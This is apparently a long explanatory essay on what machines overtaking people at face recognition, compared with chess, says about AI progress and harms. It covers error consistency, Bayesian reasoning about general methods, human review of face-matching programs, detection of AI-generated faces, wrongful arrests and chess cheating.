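Suppose two judges are each right on about 90% of the items. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. On a 100-item test, each judge makes about ten mistakes, and how often they agree depends on how many of those mistakes they share.

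| Mistakes in common | Items on which they agree | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82 | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |

For two equally accurate judges, a value of 0.44 is what we would expect if one copied the other on 44% of the items and answered the rest independently.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to object recognition, including pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average error consistency on these pictures was 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07, barely above chance, between people and a standard network. Between two quite different networks, it was 0.71. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks were probably using much the same strategy, and not the human one. Low consistency is stronger evidence of different strategies than high consistency is of a shared strategy, because two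 judges could find the same items difficult for different reasons.

Those networks are now old, and *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and newer vision models. People also differ from one another more than the 2020 average suggests. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), pairs of people averaged 0.49 on another test, but individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The tests used different pictures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but some people may agree with a machine about as much as they agree with each other.

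The measure is also noisy. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, calculated that its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. When they reanalysed earlier results, the general difference between people and machines held up, but many of the reported differences between models did not.

Error consistency works worst when a machine has clearly overtaken people. Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 pairs of faces and a program on 98. Even if the person also misses both pairs that the program misses, they agree on only 82 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 78.8%, so error consistency is (0.82 − 0.788) / 0.212 = 0.15. It can't be any higher with these accuracies, however similar the two methods are. Klein and colleagues recommend making the test hard enough that people get half of it wrong, since the result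 then doesn't depend on the machine's accuracy.

A person checking a program's work can catch its errors only on items the person would have gotten right, so someone less accurate than the program may still be a useful checker if they make different mistakes.

### Should evolution count as training?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence unless researchers control for prior knowledge and experience. A developer can make a system skilled by supplying enough of either. IBM did this with hand-written rules for Deep Blue, and DeepMind did it with practice games for AlphaZero. Buckner notes that Deep Blue would have needed complete reprogramming to play anything else.

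Chollet prefers to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills from what it already has. This requires an account of what people already have, and it isn't clear whether that account should include what natural selection contributed.

The case for counting evolution as training is that selection did a lot of searching before any baby was born, which gave newborns a head start with faces. A typical network starts with random settings. If researchers count only the faces a person has seen since birth, they underestimate how much training human face recognition took. Funke and colleagues make a similar point about experience within one lifetime, arguing that it is unfair to compare a new network given 1,000 examples with an adult who has been looking at things for decades.

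Buckner gives reasons for the opposite answer. He cites Zador's argument that the genome probably holds only general wiring rules, which would mean that evolution didn't give people a store of examples. Engineers have built some similar rules into networks, such as the one that helps a network recognise an object anywhere in a picture, so networks have an inheritance too.

Buckner's argument is stronger for handwriting, his main example, than for faces, because a crude face template would easily fit in the genome. The two sides also differ in whether they count evolution's enormous search or only what it passed on to each person, which has to fit in the genome. Anyone who counts the search should presumably also count the decades engineers spent trying out network designs. Counting only the result seems better for judging how well a particular person or program learns.

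Chollet proposes treating evolved abilities as prior knowledge, listing them, and designing tests that need no other knowledge. His puzzles are meant to require only basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and shapes. This approach can't easily work for faces, because nobody can yet list everything a newborn brings to the task.

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about how far these inherited abilities reach. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes an earlier talk in Paris in which he made the same claim. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

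LeCun later co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which argues that people adapt very well, but only to tasks they evolved to handle. It also describes Hassabis's objection that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis holds that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

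Much of this dispute comes down to Firestone's distinction between competence and performance. Hassabis describes what people could do without limits on time and memory, and LeCun describes what they manage within those limits. Chess offers some support for both views, since people learned to play it well without having evolved to, yet machines play it far better. The dispute can't settle how high a standard people set at face recognition or chess, because that depends on measured performance.

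### A checklist for two contests

The table applies these checks to the 2018 face test by Phillips and colleagues and to Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue. Both machines won narrowly against very good opponents, and neither contest was large enough to prove much on its own. The case that machines are ahead depends more on how later programs performed.

| Question | Face test, 2018 | Chess match, 1997 |
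|---|---|---|
| Who represented people? | 57 examiners, plus smaller groups ranging from super-recognisers to students | One man, the world champion |
| Were the conditions alike? | The photographs were the same, but the examiners had three months | The board and rules were the same, but Deep Blue checked about 200 million positions a second |
| Who chose the material? | Researchers, who picked 20 very hard pairs | The players, through their own moves |
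| What did each side start with? | Examiners had professional training and a lifetime of seeing faces; the network had learned from labelled photographs | Kasparov had years of study; Deep Blue had rules that people wrote |
| How large was the machine's lead? | About 3 of 96 comparisons over the median examiner | One point over six games |
| Did the two sides make the same mistakes? | The AUC can't show this | The players faced different decisions, so error consistency doesn't apply |
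| Would the result hold for a changed task? | Not necessarily for moving footage or familiar faces | Not for another game, without reprogramming |

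## Is being overtaken at an evolved skill stronger evidence of what machines can do?

A fair contest can show that a machine is better than people at one task. People alarmed by the result are usually thinking about other tasks, so they need to know whether the winning method is general. A general method could learn most of what people can learn without much redesign, while a narrow method works only on one task and its close relatives. Losing at face recognition is stronger evidence of what machines can do than losing at chess only if it is stronger evidence that the winning method is general.

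### What a win does to the odds

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new method is general. A general method would beat people at faces with probability 0.9, and a narrow one with probability 0.3. If the machine wins, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that its method is general:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 = 43%

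The numerator is the probability that the method is general and wins, and the denominator is the probability that either kind of method wins. For chess, suppose fast search is enough, so a narrow method would win with probability 0.8. The probability that a winning method is general is then 0.18 / 0.82, or 22%, so the observer has learned almost nothing. The table adds two more cases.

| The win | Chance if the method is general | Chance if it is narrow | Probability afterwards that it is general |
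|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, if narrow methods usually fail | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Chess | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Faces, if narrow methods usually succeed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |
| A win that hardly anyone expected | 0.09 | 0.08 | 22% |

In the third row, the difference between faces and chess disappears. Evolution isn't part of the calculation, so it can affect the result only by making a narrow method less likely to win at faces than at chess. One can reasonably argue that it does, because if selection gave people an excellent way to recognise faces, a narrow method probably won't beat it, but one might well beat the makeshift methods people use for chess.

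The observer in the last row gave the machine only an 8% chance of winning, so the win is a shock. But it is only weak evidence that the machine uses a general method, because a win was almost as unlikely for a general method as for a narrow one. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post explains why we might be surprised that computers beat people at faces, but it gives no reason to think that the winning programs can do much else.

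### What researchers made of chess and Go

Some people once expected that a program would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that Deep Blue's victory showed a little about progress in AI, but mostly showed that a program can play superb chess using techniques that don't generalise easily. In terms of the example, people had put the chance that a narrow method would work at about 0.3 and discovered that it was closer to 0.8.

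He thinks this kind of mistake is hard to avoid. Nobody knows in advance which impressive tasks have an easy solution, and machines tend to master those tasks first. Suppose ten tasks all seem to need a general method, and each independently has a 10% chance of having a shortcut. The chance that at least one has a shortcut is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. So when a machine first masters one of these tasks, the chance that it used a shortcut is much higher than 10%.

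Yudkowsky took AlphaGo more seriously. The program beat the European Go champion 5–0 and then, in March 2016, Lee Sedol 4–1. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) points out that the program's core resembled an earlier DeepMind system, which had learned to play dozens of Atari games from screen pixels without any adjustment for each game. Yudkowsky wrote most of the article while AlphaGo was winning, then added a note that its loss in the fourth game partly invalidated what he had said about superhuman play. The loss doesn't affect his point about the method.

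AlphaGo also drew on computer vision. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, it used convolutional networks, the technology behind recent advances in labelling photographs. These networks detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image, which is also useful on a Go board. So a method that worked on natural images transferred to a very different task, as someone who finds the win at faces more alarming would predict. AlphaGo relied on records of human games at first, but Demis Hassabis said in an interview quoted in *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* that his team thought it could do without them. The following year, AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone.

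The Atari system's success is strong evidence of generality. A narrow method might easily succeed at one game, but suppose it had only a 5% chance of succeeding at dozens without changes, while a general method's chance was still 90%. Success would then raise the observer's probability that the method is general from 20% to 82%. A win in a single contest would rarely raise it as much, whether or not people evolved for the task.

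AlphaGo also lowered Yudkowsky's opinion of human brains. He reasoned that if evolution had given people a powerful general way of learning that was hard to copy, it should show in Go. When a program matched human players, he concluded that this way of learning was less impressive than he had thought. If he is right, a culturally learned game like Go may be a better test of what evolution gave people than face recognition, for which they may have special machinery.

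Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about this in January 2016, in the thread *[Link] AlphaGo*. One said that Yudkowsky's reasoning "proves too much". Go players use the same cortex as chess players, the commenter argued, so the chess programs' wins should have been a sign of general AI too. Another defended the inference, arguing that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, so going from superhuman vision to superhuman Go suggests that machines will soon be superhuman at everything. The critic answered that a laptop uses the same circuitry for spreadsheets and video games.

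The objection about chess players seems wrong because it leaves out how the machine won. Deep Blue relied on enormous searches that no person could carry out, whereas AlphaGo's networks learned from examples to judge positions, which is closer to what people do. The laptop comparison is a better objection, because even if one kind of circuit can do everything, someone still has to find the right program or training for each task.

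Yudkowsky doubts that any result will settle such arguments before general AI exists. He compares the situation to a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. He thinks people hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes this fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argues that no AI milestone can work as a fire alarm, because somebody can always say that the task turned out to be easy.

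When programs matched forensic examiners at recognizing faces, Intagliata's *Computers Go Head-to-Head with Humans on Face Recognition* presented the result mainly as a practical finding that people and computers did best together, rather than as stronger evidence of what machines can do.

### Evolution as a rival designer

The argument for taking faces more seriously assumes that evolution is a very good designer. One way to judge this is to ask how much computing it would take to repeat evolution's work. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated this for nervous systems. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per simulated second, so simulating all of them for one second would take about 10²⁸ operations. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer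 would have to run a billion times faster than real time, at about 10³⁷ operations a second.

The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ operations a second. Ordinary computers had recently been getting ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and at that rate closing the gap would take about 140 years. The estimate is very rough. Shulman and Bostrom's full range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending mostly on how detailed the simulated neurons are.

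Only a tiny part of natural selection's power can have gone into recognising faces, so outdoing humans at it is less remarkable than outdoing everything selection has achieved. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of that power goes into things unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. A better brain may not be an advantage if it uses more energy or takes longer to mature. An engineer trying to build intelligence could avoid many of these inefficiencies.

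Evolution's long head start is also less impressive when counted in updates rather than years. The essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* notes that a brain updating itself just twice a second would make about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection changes the species once per generation. Shulman and Bostrom date the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to about six million years ago, which is roughly 300,000 generations of 20 years. At two updates a second, a brain makes that many in less than two days.

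The comparison isn't exact, because each generation tests many individuals at once and so may produce a more useful change than one update in one brain. But both the comparison and the experiments on animals raised without seeing faces suggest that people owe much of their skill at recognizing faces to learning. If so, a program that outperforms people has surpassed a skill that comes from learning during their lifetimes as well as from evolution.

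We also shouldn't treat evolution as an engineer with human goals. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg warn that attempts to improve complex evolved systems often fail or backfire. They suggest asking, for any proposed human enhancement, why we haven't already evolved it. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* lists some of their possible answers, including that the environment has changed and that what evolution selected for differs from what we value. Both apply to matching photographs of strangers. Our ancestors had no photographs, and selection favoured people who left more descendants, not people with a high AUC, so doing better than evolution at this task is no great feat.

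Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers use evolution in almost the opposite way, to argue that AI is feasible. They reason that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably do so too. This argument is most convincing if evolution is a poor designer, whereas the argument for alarm about machines recognizing faces requires evolution to be a good one. Someone could hold moderate versions of both, but the more easily a skill evolved, the weaker the evidence a machine's matching it gives of what machines can do.

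Shulman and Bostrom raise a further worry about the feasibility argument. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who wondered about it would live on one of those planets. On one common way of reasoning, our having evolved is therefore no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Another common way strongly favours the view that it is fairly easy, because more observers like us would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom look instead for abilities that evolved more than once, such as tool use, which crows and octopuses developed independently.

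By this test, recognising faces can't be extraordinarily hard, because paper wasps evolved a form of it separately from mammals. Honeybees can also learn to tell human faces apart, with brains that Shulman and Bostrom say have just under a million neurons. But a wasp can't do everything that a person does with the 5,000 faces they know. Shulman and Bostrom also caution that animals may behave similarly using quite different methods, some of which can't develop much further. The two compare such methods to chess programs, which beat people but are hard to adapt to other tasks.

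Evolution may be more useful for setting an upper limit on how hard a task is. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) notes that brains can do every mental task people do, and argues from thermodynamics that evolution can't have needed more than 10⁴⁵ useful operations to find the brain's learning algorithm. Researchers had probably used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations by 2025, and he expected that total to grow about 1,000-fold by 2030.

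Erdil assumes that the amount of computing researchers will need to find good enough algorithms is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ on a logarithmic scale. A 1,000-fold increase covers three of those fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithms by 2030. He halves this to allow for doubts about the model, then says the true figure should be higher because engineers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing. His forecast doesn't depend on whether machines have beaten people at face recognition.

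### Can a narrow method win at faces?

Specialised programs beat students at matching strangers' faces in O'Toole and colleagues' 2007 test, years before deep neural networks became the field's main method. So a narrow method's chance of beating ordinary people seems closer to 0.8 than to 0.3.

Another general reason to expect this comes from the guest column that Scientific American published after AlphaGo's victory, which argues that machines will probably replace people in any well-defined task, since a specialised device doesn't have to be good at anything else. The column compares this to diving, reporting that people have swum down to 331 feet without equipment and 702 feet with aids such as fins and weights, but have reached the bottom of the sea, 5.9 miles down, in machines. Face matching is a well-defined task, unlike most of what people do with faces, such as noticing that a friend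 is upset and working out why.

Deep neural networks also had millions of labelled photographs of faces to learn from, an advantage they wouldn't have at many other tasks. A critic in the *[Link] AlphaGo* thread pointed out that machines had reached human-level vision only on specific tasks with large labelled datasets, and that even hand-written programs had beaten people at some narrow vision tasks.

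Another commenter was more hopeful, and concluded from AlphaGo that machines could now learn to do any human task better than people if they had enough training data. Others objected that nobody knew how much was enough. For some tasks there may never be enough, because the world changes too quickly. One asked, for example, how useful data from the 1950s would be for predicting today's American economy.

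A figure lower than 0.8 may be fair for forensic examiners, because programs took about ten years longer to match them than to match students, and the one that did was a deep neural network. But examiners evolved no differently from students. They are harder to beat because of what they have learned, and they owe at least part of their skill to professional training.

### The general models that followed

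Someone who finds machines' win at face recognition alarming can reply that the same family of methods later produced general AI models. Anyone who dismissed image recognition in 2016 as a narrow trick would have missed what those methods could do. Erdil gives examples of people who didn't foresee this. Most AI systems of the mid-2010s learned from labelled examples, as face networks do, and many economists expected AI to remain a tool for making predictions. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. According to Erdil, it included none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions.

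This is a strong reply, but it shows only that a family of methods was general. The face programs themselves were not, since a network trained on faces can't write software. To get general models, researchers kept the basic approach of training a many-layered network on a very large number of examples, but they changed a lot else, including how the networks learned. Much of the later progress came from training without labels. So whether beating humans at face recognition was a sign of generality depends on whether "the method" means the program that won or the whole approach.

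Face recognition was only one of the successes of deep neural networks, which also named objects in photographs, played Atari games and beat Lee Sedol at Go. One commenter in the 2016 thread thought AlphaGo was exactly as informative about near-term AI as the 2012 success at naming objects. AlphaZero then used the same approach to win at chess. Its victory was better evidence of a general method than the 2007 win at face recognition, even though chess is the culturally learned skill. Once researchers know how a program works, they can judge directly how far its method might transfer, and knowing the evolutionary age of the task adds little.

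The general models have also made both wins less informative. An observer who has seen what these models can do might already be 95% sure that the approach is general. With the original likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.3, the win at faces would raise that confidence to about 98%. The win at chess, with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.8, would raise it to about 95.5%.

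## Does being overtaken at faces do more harm than being overtaken at chess?

Machines' success with faces could do more harm than their success at chess, even if it is no better a guide to what machines will do next. Border agencies and police forces act on the output of face recognition programs, and they usually rely on a person to catch the programs' mistakes. Most people are now worse than the best programs at comparing strangers' faces, so it's unclear how much protection that person provides.

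### Giving a person the last word

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments on how well people use a computer's answers. Online volunteers first compared 84 pairs of faces by themselves. They then compared another 84, and some saw an answer with each pair, such as "Computer says: same". These volunteers still made the final decision, and the researchers asked them to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong. In four of the experiments, the researchers also told them exactly how accurate the computer was.

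The answers came from a real neural network, but it had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers made some of its answers wrong. In most of the experiments, they changed the answers for the pairs that the network had rated closest to borderline.

| The computer | Computer alone | People alone | People with the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Very accurate, and showed a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
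| Accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accurate, but people didn't know how accurate | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Poor | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor, but people didn't know how poor | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every group with a reasonably accurate computer improved, but none reached the computer's score. In the first experiment, anyone who copied all the computer's answers would have been right 97.6% of the time. The volunteers knew this figure but still averaged 83.5%, because they often overruled correct answers. They also tended to go along with wrong answers, which lowered their accuracy by about 5 percentage points on pairs showing the same person and 15 on pairs showing two different people.

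The last experiment should have given people their best chance of beating the computer, because one version of the computer made mistakes only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock expected the volunteers to fix these obvious errors and accept everything else, but the volunteers did not do so reliably enough to beat it. The poorly performing computer did little harm to people's accuracy, even when they knew only that it would be right on "most" pairs, so they evidently didn't follow it blindly.

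Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, compared these results with several statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions, and called the teamwork "highly inefficient". The volunteers were ordinary people doing a short task for £2.50. Professionals might take more care, but they may also have less time, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely more on the computer when they are hurried. If the computer is very accurate, relying on it more could improve people's decisions on average but make those people less useful as a safeguard against its mistakes.

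### Averaging two independent opinions

Phillips and colleagues used pairs from the same face test and found that averaging a person's rating with a machine's could be more accurate than the machine alone, even when the person was clearly worse than the machine. The 73 participants, who ranged from students to forensic examiners, rated each pair on the five-point scale described earlier without seeing the machine's answers. The researchers converted the machine's similarity scores to the same scale before averaging.

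The machine had an AUC of 0.947. Averaging its ratings with a person's generally helped if the person's AUC was at least about 0.855, which is 0.092 below the machine's. A rating below 3 means "same person" and a rating above 3 means "different people".

| Pair | Who is in it | Machine's rating | Person's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | same person | 3.2 | 2 | 2.6 |
| B | different people | 2.8 | 4 | 3.4 |
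| C | same person | 1.2 | 4 | 2.6 |
| D | different people | 4.8 | 2 | 3.4 |

The machine is wrong about A and B, and the person is wrong about C and D, but the average is right about all four. The machine has very low confidence in its answers on A and B, so the person's answers are enough to make the average right. It has very high confidence on C and D, so the person's mistakes there don't make the average wrong.

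A person who makes the final decision has to do this weighing in their head. That requires knowing how reliable they are compared with the computer, and Carragher and Hancock cite evidence that people have only moderate insight into their own ability with faces. When Carragher and Hancock showed volunteers a similarity score, it made no statistically significant difference to how well the volunteers used the computer. Seeing the computer's answer first can also pull a person's judgement towards it, and then the two opinions being combined are no longer independent.

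The machines also differed in accuracy. Phillips and colleagues used a 2015 network that made real mistakes, whereas the computer in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment was nearly perfect. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the sensitivities in that experiment correspond to an AUC of about 0.88 for the volunteers and 0.997 for the computer. The gap of roughly 0.12 is larger than 0.092, so averaging might not have helped there either.

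Averaging can reduce accuracy even with the older network. When Phillips and colleagues paired every participant with the machine, about a quarter of the pairs did worse than the machine alone, so they tried ignoring anyone whose AUC was more than 0.092 below the machine's. This raised the average AUC only from 0.962 to 0.969, but it removed the bad pairings, the worst of which had scored 0.874. They chose that limit because it gave the best results on the same data, so it may work less well with new people. The best limit was 0.188 on a harder test of 20 pairs with a newer network.

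An agency that wanted to use this method would have to test its staff first and accept that some of them should take no part in the decisions. As programs improve, fewer people will be close enough to them in accuracy to help.

### Checking the machine's mistakes

Agencies often use people in a third way, to review only the pairs that the machine has accepted. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial face recognition programs on about nine million pairs of good photographs to find strangers whom the programs would wrongly match. They selected very similar-looking strangers in three ranges. Pairs in the loosest range would pass at a threshold that allowed one false match in 1,000, but not at one that allowed only one in 10,000. Pairs in the strictest range would pass at one in 100,000, but not at one in a million.

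The researchers then showed 12 pairs to each of 801 untrained reviewers, without revealing any program's verdict. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest range and 21% in the strictest. A false match that passes a strict threshold is likely to involve two people who really look alike, which would explain the higher rate. Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings therefore weaken human oversight where mistakes matter most, such as in law enforcement.

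But a strict setting still lets through far fewer mistakes in total, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a program makes a million comparisons between strangers. Set to one false match in 1,000, it produces about 1,000 false matches, and at the reviewers' error rates nearly 90 would get past a reviewer. Set to one in 100,000, it produces about ten, and two or three would get past.

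Reviewers also wrongly reject people who are who they claim to be. They accepted only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person, counting "I am not sure" as a rejection. These were among the hardest genuine matches, and three quarters of all the pairs showed different people, which may have made reviewers suspicious. Ordinary travellers would probably be accepted more often, but a system that stopped even a few per cent of them would create long queues to catch very rare impostors. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) reports that computer assistance can help people notice rare mismatches, though it can also bias them.

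Reviewers' false acceptance rates also varied almost twofold across the four programs, although the programs were about equally accurate. If this difference is real, agencies should choose a program partly by how well people can spot its errors. It may not be, because each program contributed only three pairs of strangers in each range, so one unusually similar pair could account for much of the difference.

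### Faces that a computer made

Machines can also produce faces, and people need to tell these from photographs. Earlier studies mostly tested generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images of faces and another is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. The first gradually learns to make images that the second can't detect.

People can do worse than chance at spotting AI-generated faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), viewers saw one face at a time and said whether it was real. Untrained super-recognisers identified 41% of the synthetic faces, and two groups of typical viewers identified 30% and 31%. Guessing at random would have identified about half, so the viewers must have tended to call synthetic faces real.

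Gray and colleagues describe a possible reason proposed by Miller and colleagues. Generators tend to produce faces that are close to average, which makes them look familiar, and viewers may take that familiarity as a sign that the faces are real. If this is right, a lifetime of looking at real faces can mislead people when they judge whether a face is real.

About five minutes of training helped viewers spot AI-generated faces. They saw examples of common faults, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd join between hair and forehead, and then practised on ten faces with feedback. Super-recognisers and typical viewers improved by similar amounts. The researchers infer that super-recognisers had been relying on something other than these faults, since they would otherwise have had less to learn. One earlier attempt at training raised accuracy by about ten points, but another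 found no significant benefit from any of the three methods it tried. The University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* lists whether the new training lasts as a question for future research. Generators also change, so viewers may soon need to learn to spot different faults.

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports much higher human scores, with 1,667 adults getting 85% right. They judged real photographs and versions of them that two general AI products, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, had produced in July 2025. Four practice trials with feedback may have helped, but the kind of fake probably mattered more. Average accuracy also fell with age, from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties.

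In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nearly all of the same portraits to 19 multimodal models. In June 2026 the best models equalled young adults. Four weeks later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, about four points above people in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits, but it labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. The models' answers also depended on details of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell as low as 84.5% when the researchers changed the labelled examples shown before the test.

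The human observers made the two kinds of mistake about equally often. That isn't always an advantage, because the best balance depends on how common fakes are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 profile pictures on a website are fake and each detector performs as it did in the study.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 85 | about 1,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | about 150 |
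| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | about 2,200 |

On this website, most of the people whom any of these detectors flagged would be innocent. GPT-5.6 Sol does best mainly because it rarely labels a picture fake. All three would do worse if the fakes came from a newer generator or if someone had altered the pictures to avoid detection.

Knowing the person in the picture may not help either. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that finding from tests with images of celebrities. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT makes its most convincing pictures of the most famous people, because it has probably trained on more photographs of them. Fake pictures of a friend with few photographs online might therefore be easier to spot, at least for someone who knows the friend well. But recognising the face gives little protection against a good likeness, because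 the viewer still has to notice that the pictured event never happened.

Synthetic faces do harm that has no real counterpart in chess, since a game invented by a chess program doesn't put anyone at risk of harassment. Gray and colleagues mention fake social media accounts whose owners used synthetic faces to seem credible and then harassed people.

### Searching millions of faces

The most serious harm from face recognition comes from searches that no person could perform. In the Detroit theft investigation described earlier, police searched about 49 million photographs. At five seconds per photograph, a person working without sleep would need almost eight years to look through them all.

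A person can check the shortlist that a search produces, but people are bad at this too. Carragher and Hancock describe a 2015 study by White, Dunn and colleagues in which a commercial program picked the eight faces most similar to each target. Participants were correct only 45% of the time when the right person was among the eight, and also only 45% of the time when that person was absent and they should have rejected every face. Passport officers who used such software in their daily work were also wrong on more than half of the trials.

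The Detroit case shows how several human checks can fail one after another. An analyst picked Robert Williams from the program's candidates, and then a security contractor, who had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft, picked him out of a set of photographs. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The contractor's choice was not independent evidence, because the program had already searched 49 million photographs for people who resembled the thief in the footage. Such a large search was bound to find some, and anyone who compared Williams with the same footage was likely to see the resemblance too.

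In a 2024 settlement, the city paid Williams $300,000, and its police agreed not to arrest people based on face recognition results alone. Such a rule is useful only if the additional evidence comes from something other than the face, such as a phone record or an alibi check.

None of this required the program to be better than people. A program only as accurate as an average student could still search 49 million photographs, and it would probably produce more wrongful arrests than a good one. Improved accuracy reduces wrongful arrests but increases the harm from surveillance, because a government with cameras in every street could use a nearly perfect program to find out who attends a protest, visits a clinic or meets a journalist. It could do this without ever arresting the wrong person. People used to have some protection from this kind of surveillance because following everyone took too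 many police officers.

### Chess after defeat

Being overtaken has done much less harm to chess players. More people play than ever, as Stafford reported. Players use engines to check their games and prepare openings, and an amateur can now get better analysis from a phone than a world champion could once get from a team of assistants. Some leading players have borrowed ideas from AlphaZero, such as advancing the pawns at the edge of the board early.

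Chess engines did force some changes. In the 1990s organisers stopped adjourning long games overnight, partly because players could analyse the position by computer before play resumed. Cheating is the more serious problem. In 2019 organisers caught a grandmaster with a phone in the toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg. Cheating is more tempting online, where a player can run an engine in another window with nobody else in the room. Honest players also suffer, because a brilliant move can now make others suspect them of cheating.

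Cheating at chess is one harm that depends on machines having overtaken people, since nobody would gain much by secretly consulting an engine that played worse than they did. Face searches became useful because they were fast, and they could hurt people well before they were more accurate than people. Chess may therefore be the clearer case of harm from being overtaken, as opposed to harm from having the machines at all. It is still a much smaller harm, since when a player cheats, someone usually loses a game, a prize or a reputation.

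Chess was also protected because people play it for its own sake. A stronger engine doesn't spoil a match between two people as long as neither of them uses it. People who compare passport photographs for a living don't have this protection, because their employer wants the right answer and has no particular reason to want it from a person.

### What losing does to self-regard

In *The AI Effect*, Santoro and Monin (2023) asked people to rate how essential various traits are to being human. Participants who had first read about advances in AI gave higher ratings than the others to traits that people think distinguish them from machines. Someone who thinks that machines can calculate but can't love, for example, might respond to news of a machine's success by deciding that love matters more to being human.

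This suggests that people can cope with a defeat fairly easily by changing what they take pride in. After 1997, chess players could say that the computer merely calculated while they understood the game. Someone who loses to a program at faces could also say that it matches photographs but doesn't care who anyone is. However, ratings people give just after reading an article are weak evidence of how they will feel years later, or of how people who have built their lives around the skill would feel.

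Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo, and gave as one reason that AI could not be defeated. Go is a culturally learned skill of recent origin, but being overtaken at it evidently still hurt him. For most people, losing to a program at matching faces may be no more upsetting than learning that a dog has a better sense of smell.

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether losing to a machine at an evolved skill hurts more than losing at a learned one. Researchers could tell randomly assigned groups about machines' success at different skills and then measure how threatened they felt. The experiment would need several evolved skills, such as walking and judging tone of voice, and several learned ones, such as reading and arithmetic, because face recognition and chess differ in many other ways. It would also need to measure how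 much each participant values each skill.

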